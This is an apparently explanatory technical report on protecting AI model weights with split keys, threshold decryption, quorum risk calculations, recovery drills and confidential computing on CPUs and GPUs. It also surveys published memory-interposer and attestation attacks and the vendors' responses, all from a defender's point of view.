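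David Chaum's 1982 dissertation, *Computer Systems Established, Maintained and Trusted*, had already described another use for a group of key holders. It proposed sealed "vaults" that, much like some of today's HSMs, destroy their contents when anyone tries to open them. A group of trustees could safely set up a destroyed vault again.

The usual way to divide a key is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through any one point. The following example uses a 2-of-3 quorum, in which any two of the three holders can recover the secret. To keep the numbers small, the secret is between 0 and 10, and the computer replaces every result with its remainder after division by 11.

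Let the secret be 7. The computer picks a second number at random, say 6, and calculates 7 + 6*x* for each holder:

- Holder 1 gets 13, which becomes 2.
- Holder 2 gets 19, which becomes 8.
- Holder 3 gets 25, which becomes 3.

Holders 1 and 2 can together see that the line rises by 6 from one holder to the next. Subtracting 6 from holder 1's share, which is 2, gives −4, and adding 11 gives the secret, 7. The other two pairs get the same answer. On their own, holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the random number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one random number, and all those numbers were equally likely, so holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from this share.

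To require three holders, the computer uses a curve such as 7 + 6*x* + 2*x*², because three points are needed to determine a curve of this kind. Information dispersal, described earlier, uses the same kind of curve but fills every coefficient with data instead of random numbers.

### Rebuilding the key or never assembling it

The holders can use a divided root key in two ways. The simpler is to combine enough shares to rebuild it. The machine that rebuilds the key then briefly has all of it in memory, and an attacker who copies it from there no longer needs the holders. Rebuilding the key only inside an HSM reduces this risk.

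Threshold decryption lets the holders of a key's shares decrypt without assembling the key. Some public-key methods decrypt by raising a number from the ciphertext to the power of the private key. With a private key of 7 and a ciphertext number of 2, the result is 2⁷, or 128. If one holder has 3 and another has 4, which add up to 7, the first calculates 2³ = 8 and the second 2⁴ = 16, and 8 × 16 = 128. Neither holder has to send anyone their share. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could work back from 8 to 3, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or elliptic curves. With Shamir shares, the computer that combines the results also has to weight each one according to which holders took part.

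*The Computer System Trail* (2026) divides the process into four operations. Setup produces a single public key and, for each holder, a share of the private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key. Each holder then uses its share to make a partial decryption, which doesn't reveal the message by itself. A computer combines enough of these partial decryptions to recover the message.

In a design for model weights, the holders jointly decrypt a model's data key. Each holder can independently check the requesting machine's attestation and encrypt its partial decryption for that machine, which combines the partial decryptions in protected memory. An attacker who breaks into the machine gets that model's data key but not the root key that protects the other data keys. An administrator who edits one holder's release policy gets only that holder's partial decryption.

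The method is less mature than ordinary encryption. *Thetacrypt* (2025) reports that NIST was still standardising threshold protocols. The arithmetic in the example also belongs to the same family as the elliptic curves that AI has probably weakened. Lattice-based methods such as ML-KEM are harder to split among several holders because partial decryptions can leak the shares. To prevent this, each holder adds a little random noise, but the combined noise must stay small enough to keep the result correct. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) describes this problem for homomorphic encryption and notes that solving it usually adds a lot of complexity.

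A developer can avoid the difficulty by splitting each data key with Shamir's secret sharing. Each holder encrypts its share with an AES key in its own HSM, and the approved machine combines the shares. The machine needs the complete data key anyway, so assembling it there creates no new exposure, and there is no root key to steal. The shares still need post-quantum protection on their way to the machine.

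### Choosing a quorum

*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a key service for protected machines that offers both full copies and Shamir shares of the root key. With full copies, the first server generates the key and sends it to every other server that passes attestation, so the key survives as long as one server does. But a thief then needs to break into only one server, rather than several as with shares.

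The table compares such arrangements, assuming that each holder has a 5% yearly chance of losing a share or full copy of the key and a 2% yearly chance of having it stolen, and that all these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing the key | Yearly chance of its theft |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 2% |
| Five holders with full copies | 0.00003% | 9.6% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
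| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |

In the 2-of-3 case, the developer loses the key if at least two shares disappear. There are three possible pairs, each with a chance of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, and all three shares disappear with a chance of 0.05³. Together this makes 0.73%. For any *k*-of-*n* quorum, the general formula is:

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *q*ⁱ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from *i* = *m* to *i* = *n*

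C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. For theft, *q* is 2% and *m* is *k*. For loss, *q* is 5% and *m* is *n* − *k* + 1, the smallest number of lost shares that leaves fewer than *k*.

Both 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 make theft and loss of the key less likely than a single holder does. Requiring all three holders in a group of three makes key theft extremely unlikely but nearly triples the single holder's risk of loss. The design with two live sites in the earlier comparison had a model theft risk of about 4% a year, almost all of it from the live machines. Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 would reduce that risk by about 0.1 percentage points but give the developer a one-in-seven chance of losing the model each year.

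Permanent loss is also far more likely to come from losing the key than from losing every replica. In the earlier example, three well-separated replicas would all be lost about once in 750,000 years. A 3-of-5 quorum would lose the key about once in 860 years, so adding a fourth replica would be wasted effort until the developer protects the key better.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, split the key to the encrypted votes in its 2025 election among three trustees. Decryption required all three parts (a 3-of-3 quorum), so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. One trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could decrypt the result, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. As heise online's *WTF* observes, the cryptographers had apparently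 considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

The IACR held a new election. DIGIT reports that the IACR also changed to a 2-of-3 quorum, introduced written procedures and replaced the trustee. The IACR could repeat its vote, but a developer in the same position would have to train a new model.

Regular checks reduce the risk of loss further. If each holder proves every month that its share still works, and the others help replace any missing share, a 2-of-3 quorum fails only if two shares disappear in the same month. This reduces the 0.73% risk by more than a factor of ten.

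### Shares that fail or leak together

The figures in the table are valid only if the shares are independent. A 3-of-5 quorum survives the loss of two shares and the theft of two, so no single event should reach more than two. Five shares therefore need at least three buildings. If one building holds three shares, a fire there destroys the key, and a burglar there can steal it. In general, for a *k*-of-*n* quorum, one event should destroy at most *n* − *k* shares and expose at most *k* − 1.

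The same test applies to HSM vendors. Suppose all five shares are in modules from one vendor, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of finding a flaw that opens all of them. The risk of theft then rises about 65-fold, from 0.008% to 0.51%. Using three vendors, with at most two shares in each vendor's modules, would remove that single point of failure, but the developer would have to maintain three kinds of equipment.

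It is harder to keep the shares independent of a single employer. If all five holders are employees, the company can order them to hand over their shares, and an impostor who takes over the chief executive's email account may be able to do the same. A court order or bankruptcy could also affect all five at once. Outside holders, such as a law firm or another technology company, would make the shares more independent. But the developer can't order outsiders to respond in the middle of the night, and they may have little interest in looking after a smart card once their contract ends.

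The developer can also spread any shares held on servers across different makes of TEE. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the messaging service Signal, whose SVR3 system divides users' recovery secrets among different makes of protected hardware and different cloud providers. A flaw in one make exposes too few shares to reveal a secret. TeeDAO also lets the group of servers change. If a hardware maker revokes a version, the remaining servers vote to remove any server that uses it, then divide the secret again among the new group. Compromised servers can send false messages as well as fall silent, so TeeDAO needs four servers to tolerate one compromised server and seven to tolerate two.

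Xu and colleagues assume that each type of hardware needs a separate attack. Their prototype uses Intel SGX, Intel TDX and Hygon CSV, but the first two come from the same company. TDX also relies on an SGX enclave to sign its attestations, so a serious flaw in SGX could undermine both. A developer that counts products without checking what they share may overestimate its protection.

Stolen shares also accumulate over time. A thief who copies one share this year and another in three years has enough for a 2-of-3 quorum. If each share has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, the chance that at least two are stolen within ten years is 8.8%.

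Holders can prevent this by refreshing their shares, which doesn't require anyone to assemble the secret. In the small example, they add to the old line a random line that passes through zero, such as 3*x*. The shares 2, 8 and 3 become 5, 3 and 1. Any two new shares still give the secret, 7, but an old share combined with a new one does not. To keep the change secret, each holder picks its own random line through zero and sends every other holder only that holder's value.

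Refreshing the shares every year cuts the ten-year theft risk from 8.8% to 1.2%. *Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data* gives the example of a weekly refresh, which would leave an attacker a week to break into enough servers. The holders have to erase their old shares, including any in backups, or a thief can still collect them. If the remaining holders leave a departing employee out of the refresh, that person's share also becomes useless.

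### A safe that needed its own contents

Sometimes the key survives but nobody can use it. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an outage of Google's internal password manager on 27 September 2012. Google's transport team had emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on the company's buses had changed. So many people looked up the new password that the main copy of the password manager stopped responding. The system sent the traffic to the second copy, which failed in the same way. The service had run for five years without an outage, and the engineer on call had no experience of repairing it.

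A restart required a smart card for an HSM, according to passages from the book that readers quoted on Hacker News. Engineers in Australia had a card in a safe, but the combination was in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorised the combination to another safe. The engineers in Australia eventually spent an hour drilling their safe open, but the cards inside produced the same error message. The team needed another hour to realise the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was in correctly. One commenter remembered a different version, with a mallet and then a locksmith.

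Google had kept spare cards in separate places, which is a good defence against loss, but the way to reach them failed. The password manager needed a card, the card was in a safe, and the combination to the safe was in the password manager. Engineers call this a circular dependency. It can go unnoticed for years, until everything has to be started from scratch.

A key service can easily come to depend on systems that depend on it. Its administrators may log in through an identity service whose servers need keys from the key service to start. The recovery instructions may be on an internal website behind the same login. At an AI company, engineers may also be used to asking the company's own model for help with faults, and that model may have stopped.

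The developer should therefore list everything the key service needs in order to start, and remove anything that depends on the key service. Power, a local HSM, local accounts and printed instructions should be enough. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of the same book by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, warns that a restart from scratch may reveal unexpected dependency loops and capacity shortages. It recommends disaster tests under controlled conditions to find these problems beforehand.

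### When the key service refuses everyone

A key service may be running and still reject every machine that requests a key, for example because a certificate is expired or invalid. Xurrent's *the 12 weirdest root causes in internet history* describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud began to fail around the world on 29 February 2012, although nobody had installed anything new. Software that created certificates had calculated their expiry date by adding one to the year, which gave 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist.

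Joyner and colleagues advise against making recovery depend on the clock. Google's internal system for encrypted connections uses certificates without expiry dates and distributes lists of revoked certificates. They accept time limits on access that the developer wants to be temporary, such as the hourly permissions in the earlier example, if engineers can repair the system without relying on the clock. They also warn engineers not to switch off certificate checks to get through an outage, because that would let attackers in too.

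The verifier may also be unreachable. In June 2025, a fault in the system that authorises requests to Google Cloud made requests fail across dozens of regions within minutes, according to ByteByteGo's *How the Google Cloud Outage Crashed the Internet*. Google's public status page also went down. The authorisation program crashed when it read blank fields, according to DEV Community's summary of Google's incident report. Recovery was slow because hundreds of copies of the program restarted together and overwhelmed the database they all needed. Servers should therefore wait a random time before retrying requests to a recovering key service.

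A chip maker can cause the same kind of failure by revoking old firmware. If the release policy follows the maker's list automatically and the developer hasn't yet installed the new version, every machine fails its next check. Joyner and colleagues describe a similar danger with lists of revoked login credentials. They also describe a safeguard in which each server refuses a list that would revoke its own credentials, so an attacker who controls the list can disable at most about half of the servers at a time.

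Machines that request the weights must not make that decision themselves. Instead, the key service could hold back any new rule that would disqualify more than, say, a quarter of the live machines until two people confirm it. This leaves a known flaw open a little longer, but it prevents one bad list entry from stopping the whole service.

Joyner and colleagues recommend blocking older firmware only after the security fix that replaces it has proved stable. Standby sites need special attention because servers that have been off for a year may have firmware that the policy no longer accepts. Spare parts can also be too old to recognise the key that signed the update. The developer would discover either problem only when it needed the equipment.

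### Refusing, caching or releasing locally

Gutmann points out in *Availability and Security* that when something goes wrong, security requires a system to stop, while availability requires it to keep running. If a key service kept running by releasing keys without a check, an attacker would only have to overload the verifier to get them. The realistic options are to refuse to release keys, to keep keys temporarily at each site, or to give each region its own key service.

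Refusing causes little disruption in a short outage, because a live server needs the data key only when it restarts. If updates restart each of a site's 40 servers once a week, about three or four would restart during an outage as long as AWS's in October 2025, and the developer could postpone most of those updates. This assumes that the running servers' permissions outlast the outage. The greater danger is an event that stops the servers and the key service together, such as a power cut. All 40 servers then need the key at once, and a standby site can't take over because it needs the key too.

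A cache reduces that danger. A small protected machine at each site could keep the data key for up to 24 hours after its last contact with the key service and give it to local servers that pass attestation. The site could then restart its servers during that time without outside help. However, the developer couldn't completely withdraw the site's access until the 24 hours ended, and the cache might approve a software version the developer had withdrawn since the last contact.

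If the cached key is only in memory, a power cut erases it. The machine could store the key on disk, encrypted with another key built into its chip. Zhou and colleagues object to relying on such built-in keys because nobody can replace one after it has leaked, and because the data are lost if the chip fails. For a cache, only the leak is serious, because the key service still has the original key.

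Each cache is also another place where thieves could find the key. If three sites have caches, each with a 0.1% yearly risk of theft, the total risk in a design with two live sites and a 2-of-3 quorum rises from 4.1% to 4.4%. That is a modest increase in exchange for being able to restart after a power cut, but it may be too much for a model with dangerous capabilities.

A regional key service has its own verifier and HSMs, so it can keep working when the connection to other regions fails. If each of three regions has the complete root key, any region can work alone, but a thief can choose the weakest of the three. If each region has one share of a 2-of-3 quorum, a thief must steal two shares, but a region that loses contact with both others can't release any keys. As Google Cloud's outage shows, regional services also need protection from faults that reach every region at once. The developer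 should therefore try each policy change in one region before sending it to the others.

Whichever option the developer chooses, a server that loses its permission shouldn't destroy anything it can't get back. In February 2017, a login token failure at Google logged out millions of users, and 32,000 home WiFi devices reset themselves to factory settings, according to Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. A model server that erases the decrypted weights and the data key should keep the encrypted replica and the wrapped key. It can then reload the model as soon as the key service recovers, without first downloading a terabyte.

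### Emergency access

A developer also needs a plan for recovering the weights if the normal release of keys fails completely. Any such plan is also a plaintext path, because whoever can carry it out can obtain the weights. A 3-of-5 quorum with a 0.008% yearly theft risk is of little use if one administrator has an emergency password with a 1% yearly risk, because an attacker will target the password instead. The total risk of key theft is then about 1% a year.

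Attackers may also cause the emergency. If they know engineers bypass attestation when the verifier is down, they can overload the verifier and wait for the bypass. Joyner and colleagues warn that special accounts that escape revocation are very attractive targets. The researchers accept that emergency access may be less convenient than normal access but want its rules to be just as strict.

The safest emergency procedure restores the key service and leaves the weights encrypted. The holders bring their shares of the root key to a new HSM, which rebuilds the key internally. A new key service then releases data keys under the usual policy, and only to machines that pass attestation. No one ever has the root key or the decrypted weights on an ordinary computer.

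This doesn't help if attestation itself fails, for instance because a chip maker has revoked the firmware on every server. The holders could then approve an exception for the old firmware, limited to listed chips at listed sites and valid for two days. The servers would still have to prove they were running approved software. An attacker could exploit the firmware flaw during those two days, so the developer has to decide whether the outage is worse than that risk.

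Emergency credentials have to work when the company's normal login system doesn't, and they have to outlast the outage. Joyner and colleagues compare short-lived credentials to a time bomb because they can expire while engineers are still making repairs. Longer-lived credentials give thieves more time to use them, which is another reason to require several holders. After any real use, the developer should refresh the shares and replace the credentials, since somebody may have copied them in the confusion.

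### Testing recovery without exposing the weights

A drill has to use the real shares, because a rehearsal with practice shares would not reveal that a holder had lost the real one. To avoid decrypting the weights during the drill, the developer can encrypt a file of random numbers with a separate data key and wrap that data key with the same root key that protects the model. The holders then recover the file's data key using the same cards, safes and software as in a real emergency, and a protected machine decrypts the file and compares its hash with the one on record.

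The replicas need a separate test. GCM, the encryption mode described earlier, calculates each chunk's tag from the key and the ciphertext, so a machine can check the tags without decrypting the weights. An approved machine can obtain the model's data key, check every tag in a replica, and then erase the key. If every tag matches, the key is correct and the chunks are intact.

Only a full test shows whether the standby site can run the model. The site loads the weights, runs the model on some test questions and shuts down. A problem such as outdated firmware would show up here but not in either of the smaller tests. The standby site is live during the test, but if a live site has a 2% risk of theft over a full year, an hour-long test adds only about 0.0002 percentage points to the yearly risk. The developer should keep the test date secret so that attackers can't prepare for it.

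In a 3-of-5 quorum, two drills are enough to use every share at least once. It makes sense to have engineers who didn't write the instructions carry them out, since Joyner and colleagues stress that a recovery test should also show whether people can follow them. The team should run at least one drill a year without its usual login and chat systems. Drills like these might have shown Google's engineers before 2012 which way up to insert the card.

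An attacker could also announce a fake drill and send the holders the model's wrapped data key instead of the one for the random file. Both are 40 bytes of random-looking data, so the holders couldn't tell them apart by looking. Each holder's HSM should therefore check the wrapped key against a list that the holder received in advance. Even during a drill, the holders should release their results only to a machine that has passed attestation.

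## What protects the weights once they are decrypted

Once an approved server has used the data key to decrypt a replica, the key holders and the release policy can do little more to protect that copy. Its safety then depends on the server's hardware and the building that houses it. In the earlier comparison of designs, nearly all the risk of theft came from the assumed 2% annual chance of theft at each live site. Attacks published since late 2025 suggest that the real figure depends heavily on who can spend 15 minutes alone with a server.

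### From the processor to the accelerators

The decrypted weights first appear in the processor's main memory. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt everything a protected virtual machine writes there, with a key that stays inside the processor. An administrator who copies this memory through the hypervisor, or a thief who steals the memory modules, gets ciphertext.

The weights then travel to the accelerators over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. An eavesdropper on an unprotected PCIe connection can steal a model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack that rebuilt a neural network exactly from this traffic alone. The GPU can't read the processor's encrypted memory, so software in the protected virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the ciphertext in an unprotected area of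 memory. The GPU copies the ciphertext into its own memory and decrypts it, as Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*.

The weights stay in the GPU's memory as long as the model runs, which may be weeks. Jain and colleagues write that NVIDIA's hardware controls who can read this memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. The GPU reads weights from memory for every token, and the researchers expect that encrypting each read would slow the GPU too much.

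NVIDIA's description of Hopper, its 2022 generation of chips, suggests that weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, since the GPU decrypts data before using it. The evidence on the newer Blackwell chips is less clear. The introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but the paper's detailed list of what the hardware encrypts covers only PCIe transfers, commands to the GPU and traffic between GPUs, not GPU memory.

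For Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer system that joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states". That could mean encryption or access control. StorageReview reports that the system encrypts every bus (the connections between chips), but this doesn't establish whether data is encrypted in memory. A developer should therefore assume that weights are in plaintext in the memory of all three generations unless NVIDIA states otherwise.

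A terabyte of weights needs at least six of Blackwell's B200 GPUs, which have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each. These GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The weights rarely cross NVLink once they are loaded, but an eavesdropper could try to calculate some of them from enough intermediate results. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. Hopper's multi-GPU mode does not, according to release notes quoted in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, although Jain and colleagues write that Hopper encrypts it too. A reply in the thread confirmed that an attacker with physical access could compromise the data, but suggested that equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to get, which would be unlikely to stop an intelligence agency.

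| Where the data are | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe connection to the GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access control only | Probably access control only |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext in multi-GPU mode | Encrypted |

Even an encrypted connection can reveal some information. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, found that the system encrypts the content of commands to the GPU but not the data that organise the command queue. The study also found that NVIDIA's proprietary components make the system hard for outsiders to analyse.

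### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

Plaintext is harder to reach in GPU memory than in ordinary memory modules. The memory chips are in the same sealed package as the GPU, so an attacker can't simply plug a device in between them. But anyone who gets around the access control can read the weights. Jain and colleagues consider attacks from three sources: another machine in the data centre, another customer's GPU on the same NVLink network, and a person with physical access. They cite an attack called TunnelS, which used modified drivers to copy GPU memory while the PCIe connection was idle, without interrupting the model.

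A raw copy of GPU memory is easy to turn back into a model because the usual software stores weights in large, contiguous blocks and a predictable order. CloakLM is software that shuffles the layers, scatters the pieces across physical memory and limits how fast data can leave over PCIe. The program running the model keeps a map of where everything is. Jain and colleagues measured almost normal speed with Llama and Qwen models.

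CloakLM's shuffling of the weights makes theft more laborious but doesn't provide the guarantee that encryption does. An attacker who obtains the map of their original order, or who controls the operating system or firmware, can put the weights back in order. A thief without the map still has all the numbers and can try to reorder them with no time limit. Jain and colleagues accept this and describe their aim as increasing the effort an attacker needs. CloakLM is most useful on accelerators that have no confidential computing.

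### Physical attacks on protected memory

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the encryption of processor memory. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the motherboard. They exploit a compromise that Intel and AMD made for speed and capacity. Current server processors produce the same ciphertext each time they write the same data to the same address. Someone watching the memory can therefore see when a value recurs at an address, and can sometimes work out the value without the key. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel's earlier memory encryption for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on servers.

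| Attack | Hardware | What it exposed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | A key that signs attestations | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | The contents of protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Intel's attestation keys and, on AMD, keys used by protected software | Under $1,000 |

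Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are protected environments, and DDR5 is the newer type of server memory. WireTap's researchers extracted a signing key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

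In processor memory, a model developer's keys are more exposed than its weights. The weights only pass through on their way to the GPUs, and copying a terabyte takes time, while a key is a few dozen bytes. The server should erase the data key and the plaintext weights from processor memory as soon as the GPUs have the weights. It can't erase the chip's own signing key, which is needed for the next attestation.

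The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The attack requires control of the server's operating system as well as access to its memory modules. Chuang and colleagues had to modify the operating system to steer the data they wanted onto the one memory channel they could watch. This extra step gives the developer another chance to notice an intruder, but the Intel machines they attacked still counted as fully trusted.

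### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results, but said their products were never meant to stop an attacker with this kind of physical access. Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities and later took the same position on TEE.fail. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD announced that it planned no fix for Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) it announced the same for TEE.fail. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and side channels (indirect leaks such as timing) from the threats its reference architecture protects against.

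Intel pointed to an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which tamper with memory addressing. The mode doesn't solve the larger problem, because Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both processors among those affected by the TEE.fail attack. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in existing chips, so those chips will remain vulnerable.

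Two attacks described in 2026 did not require physical access. In April, researchers presented Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of protected virtual machines on AMD servers and forge their attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how software alone could extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so a thief who has it may be able to make a compromised machine look fully up to date.

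AMD treated Fabricked as an ordinary flaw and listed firmware fixes in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. It has also fixed a firmware flaw that, unlike Fabricked, required physical access, although it considered that attack outside the scope of its protection. A developer can therefore expect fixes to firmware but not to the memory encryption. Until it has installed such a fix, the developer has to assume that the cloud provider's administrators might be able to read the weights.

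### One stolen signing key

An attestation is convincing because only a genuine chip should be able to sign it. But someone who has copied a chip's signing key can sign false attestations on any computer. TEE.fail demonstrated this with an attestation that contained meaningless measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

An attacker could use such a key to forge an attestation that he was running the developer's approved software. He would put his own temporary public key in the attestation, and the key service would encrypt the data key so that he could decrypt it. The temporary key stops him from relaying a genuine machine's attestation, but not from forging one. With the data key and any one of the encrypted replicas, he would have the whole model.

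The GPUs' attestation reports don't prevent this either. Chuang and colleagues showed they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The verifier normally relies on the approved software to check that the GPUs belong to the same server, but here that software isn't running.

If the key service accepts any genuine chip of the right type, the attacker can buy a server and extract its key without entering any of the developer's buildings. If the service accepts only listed chips, he has to reach one of those. A listed chip at a standby site works as well as one at a live site, even if the standby site has never decrypted the weights.

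This changes the earlier comparison of designs. Suppose five sites hold encrypted replicas, two of them run the model, and the other three have approved servers on standby. The yearly risk of theft was 4.1% when only the two live sites counted. If the 2% risk at each site also covers the theft of a signing key, and an impostor can reach the key service, all five count:

1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.999 ≈ 9.7%

That is slightly more than the 9.6% for five sites without encryption. Sites that only store replicas still add nothing, because they have no approved chips. A developer that prepares many standby sites for resilience may therefore lose most of the benefit of encryption.

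A key service that itself runs in protected hardware can fail more badly. If its copies give one another the root key after checking attestations, an impostor with a forged attestation can pose as a new copy and receive the key. WireTap describes a similar attack on a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain whose servers share a master secret. The researchers joined with a forged attestation and received the secret. Splitting the root key among the copies would limit an impostor to one share, provided he could join only once.

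A quorum of key holders adds little protection against a forged attestation if every holder checks only that attestation, because all of them will approve it. Each holder should check something different. For example, one could verify the attestation, another could confirm that the request came through an approved site's private network, and a third could confirm that somebody had scheduled the server to start.

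*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* draws a general distinction that applies to decrypted weights. Having more operators run the same program makes the result more reliable, because one honest operator can expose a false result, but when several operators hold the same secret, any one of them can leak it.

### Listing the chips

The most direct defence is to release keys only to named chips, as in the earlier release policy. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that a server's owner sign a certificate for the processor's identification number. The verifier checks the ordinary attestation, then confirms that the number in it matches the certificate. An attacker who can forge attestations with a signing key stolen from another chip still fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties each signing key to its chip.

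The check added about 5 milliseconds to each verification in Sakurai's tests, and registering a server took less than 8 milliseconds. Comparable methods that use a separate security chip need 300 to 550 milliseconds. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm, although Sakurai tested the Arm version in a simulator because no suitable hardware was on sale.

Intel's own scheme lets anyone who owns a platform sign for it, but works only with Intel's protected environments. AMD's gives registered cloud providers a special signing key, and Sakurai doubts that other organisations can use it. According to the Ritual essay, Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations show that a machine is in their cloud, but Google's attestation for Intel TDX did not. The essay's author could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looked the same. A developer that rents from several clouds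 therefore needs its own list and has to find out which physical chips it is renting.

All of these schemes assume that nobody has tampered with a listed server. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can enter the organisation's buildings or interfere with the hardware before delivery. A list of chips stops an attacker from decrypting the weights on their own server, but it doesn't stop a technician at the standby site from tampering with a listed one.

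### Guards, alarms and revocation

The developer then has to rely on the building's physical security. Large cloud data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and layered access control, and the Ritual essay describes an interposer attack there as difficult because too many people would know about it. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, stresses that maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Both may be right, since a colleague might notice an attack that leaves no trace on the server. Repairs give technicians regular opportunities for an attack. In the earlier example, they replaced a GPU about once a week, and each visit could last longer than the 15 minutes TEE.fail needs. The developer can require two people at every repair and move a server to a supervised workshop before anyone opens it.

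Guards at the data centre can't protect keys that exist elsewhere. Sakurai notes that the chip maker knows the signing key or the secret it comes from. A government might order the maker to hand over a key, or spies might steal it, and whoever obtained it could then impersonate a listed chip without touching it. The Ritual essay calls a government order speculative. If it happened, the developer's remaining defence would be the conditions in its release policy that don't depend on the chip, such as the private network.

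A server can also react to tampering, as some HSMs do. A sensor in the casing could cut the power when somebody opens it, and the weights in memory would soon disappear. The signing key would survive, because it comes from secrets stored permanently in the chip. The sensor therefore also has to alert the key service, which would reject the server until someone has inspected it. If each of the 120 servers in the earlier example had one false alarm every ten years, the developer would have to take a server out of service for inspection about once a month. That is tolerable, but a fault that set off every sensor at a site would shut the site down.

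A stolen attestation key can be revoked only after somebody discovers the theft, which is hard to notice because a forged attestation looks like a real one. The developer would then have to report the key to the chip maker and wait for the maker to revoke it. Sakurai's certificates are faster to revoke because the owner can withdraw one itself. Elod, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, points out that someone could also extract the key months or years before the processor is installed, for instance if it was bought second-hand.

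On Intel servers, the developer can reduce that danger with a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identity. If the developer resets each server after delivery, inside its own guarded building, and only then adds the server to the list, a key stolen during shipping will no longer match. Repeating the reset every month would limit how long a key stolen later remained useful. A reset may not help with AMD Milan processors, because an attacker can extract the root secret used to derive their keys. The safest course is to remove those processors from the release policy.

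### What the protection costs

Confidential computing's overhead is low enough for running models, as long as engineers configure it well. The Blackwell benchmark, from the company Confidential.ai, used one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. Each comparison ran the same work on the same GPUs and disks, with the protection on and with it off.

| Work | Loss of speed with protection |
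|---|---|
| One GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| A model with 229 billion weights on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model with poorly configured software | 30–40% |

The GPU's calculations barely slow down. Most of the slowdown comes from communication. Each time the processor gives the GPU a task, encrypting the command adds about 12 microseconds, and a model may need well over a hundred tasks for every token. In a test with 181 tasks per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the tasks one by one, but only 4% longer when it sent them as one prepared bundle. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also takes time, which bundling cannot remove. That is why eight GPUs slow down more than four, and why training, in which GPUs exchange far more data, slows down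 the most.

Loading the weights also takes longer, but not enough to matter. Each GPU can receive about 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted connection, so eight GPUs can load a terabyte in about 13 seconds, compared with the 13 minutes it takes to fetch the replica over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

A 3% loss means the developer with 80 live servers must buy three more. A 35% loss would mean buying more than 40, which may explain why some companies have avoided the technology. Jain and colleagues put the usual loss at 10–20%. The benchmark's first attempt showed a 16% loss for a workload whose true loss was 2%, because the GPU was still in a bad state from an earlier run. The 10–13% loss would add roughly $20–30 million to the cost of a $200 million training run.

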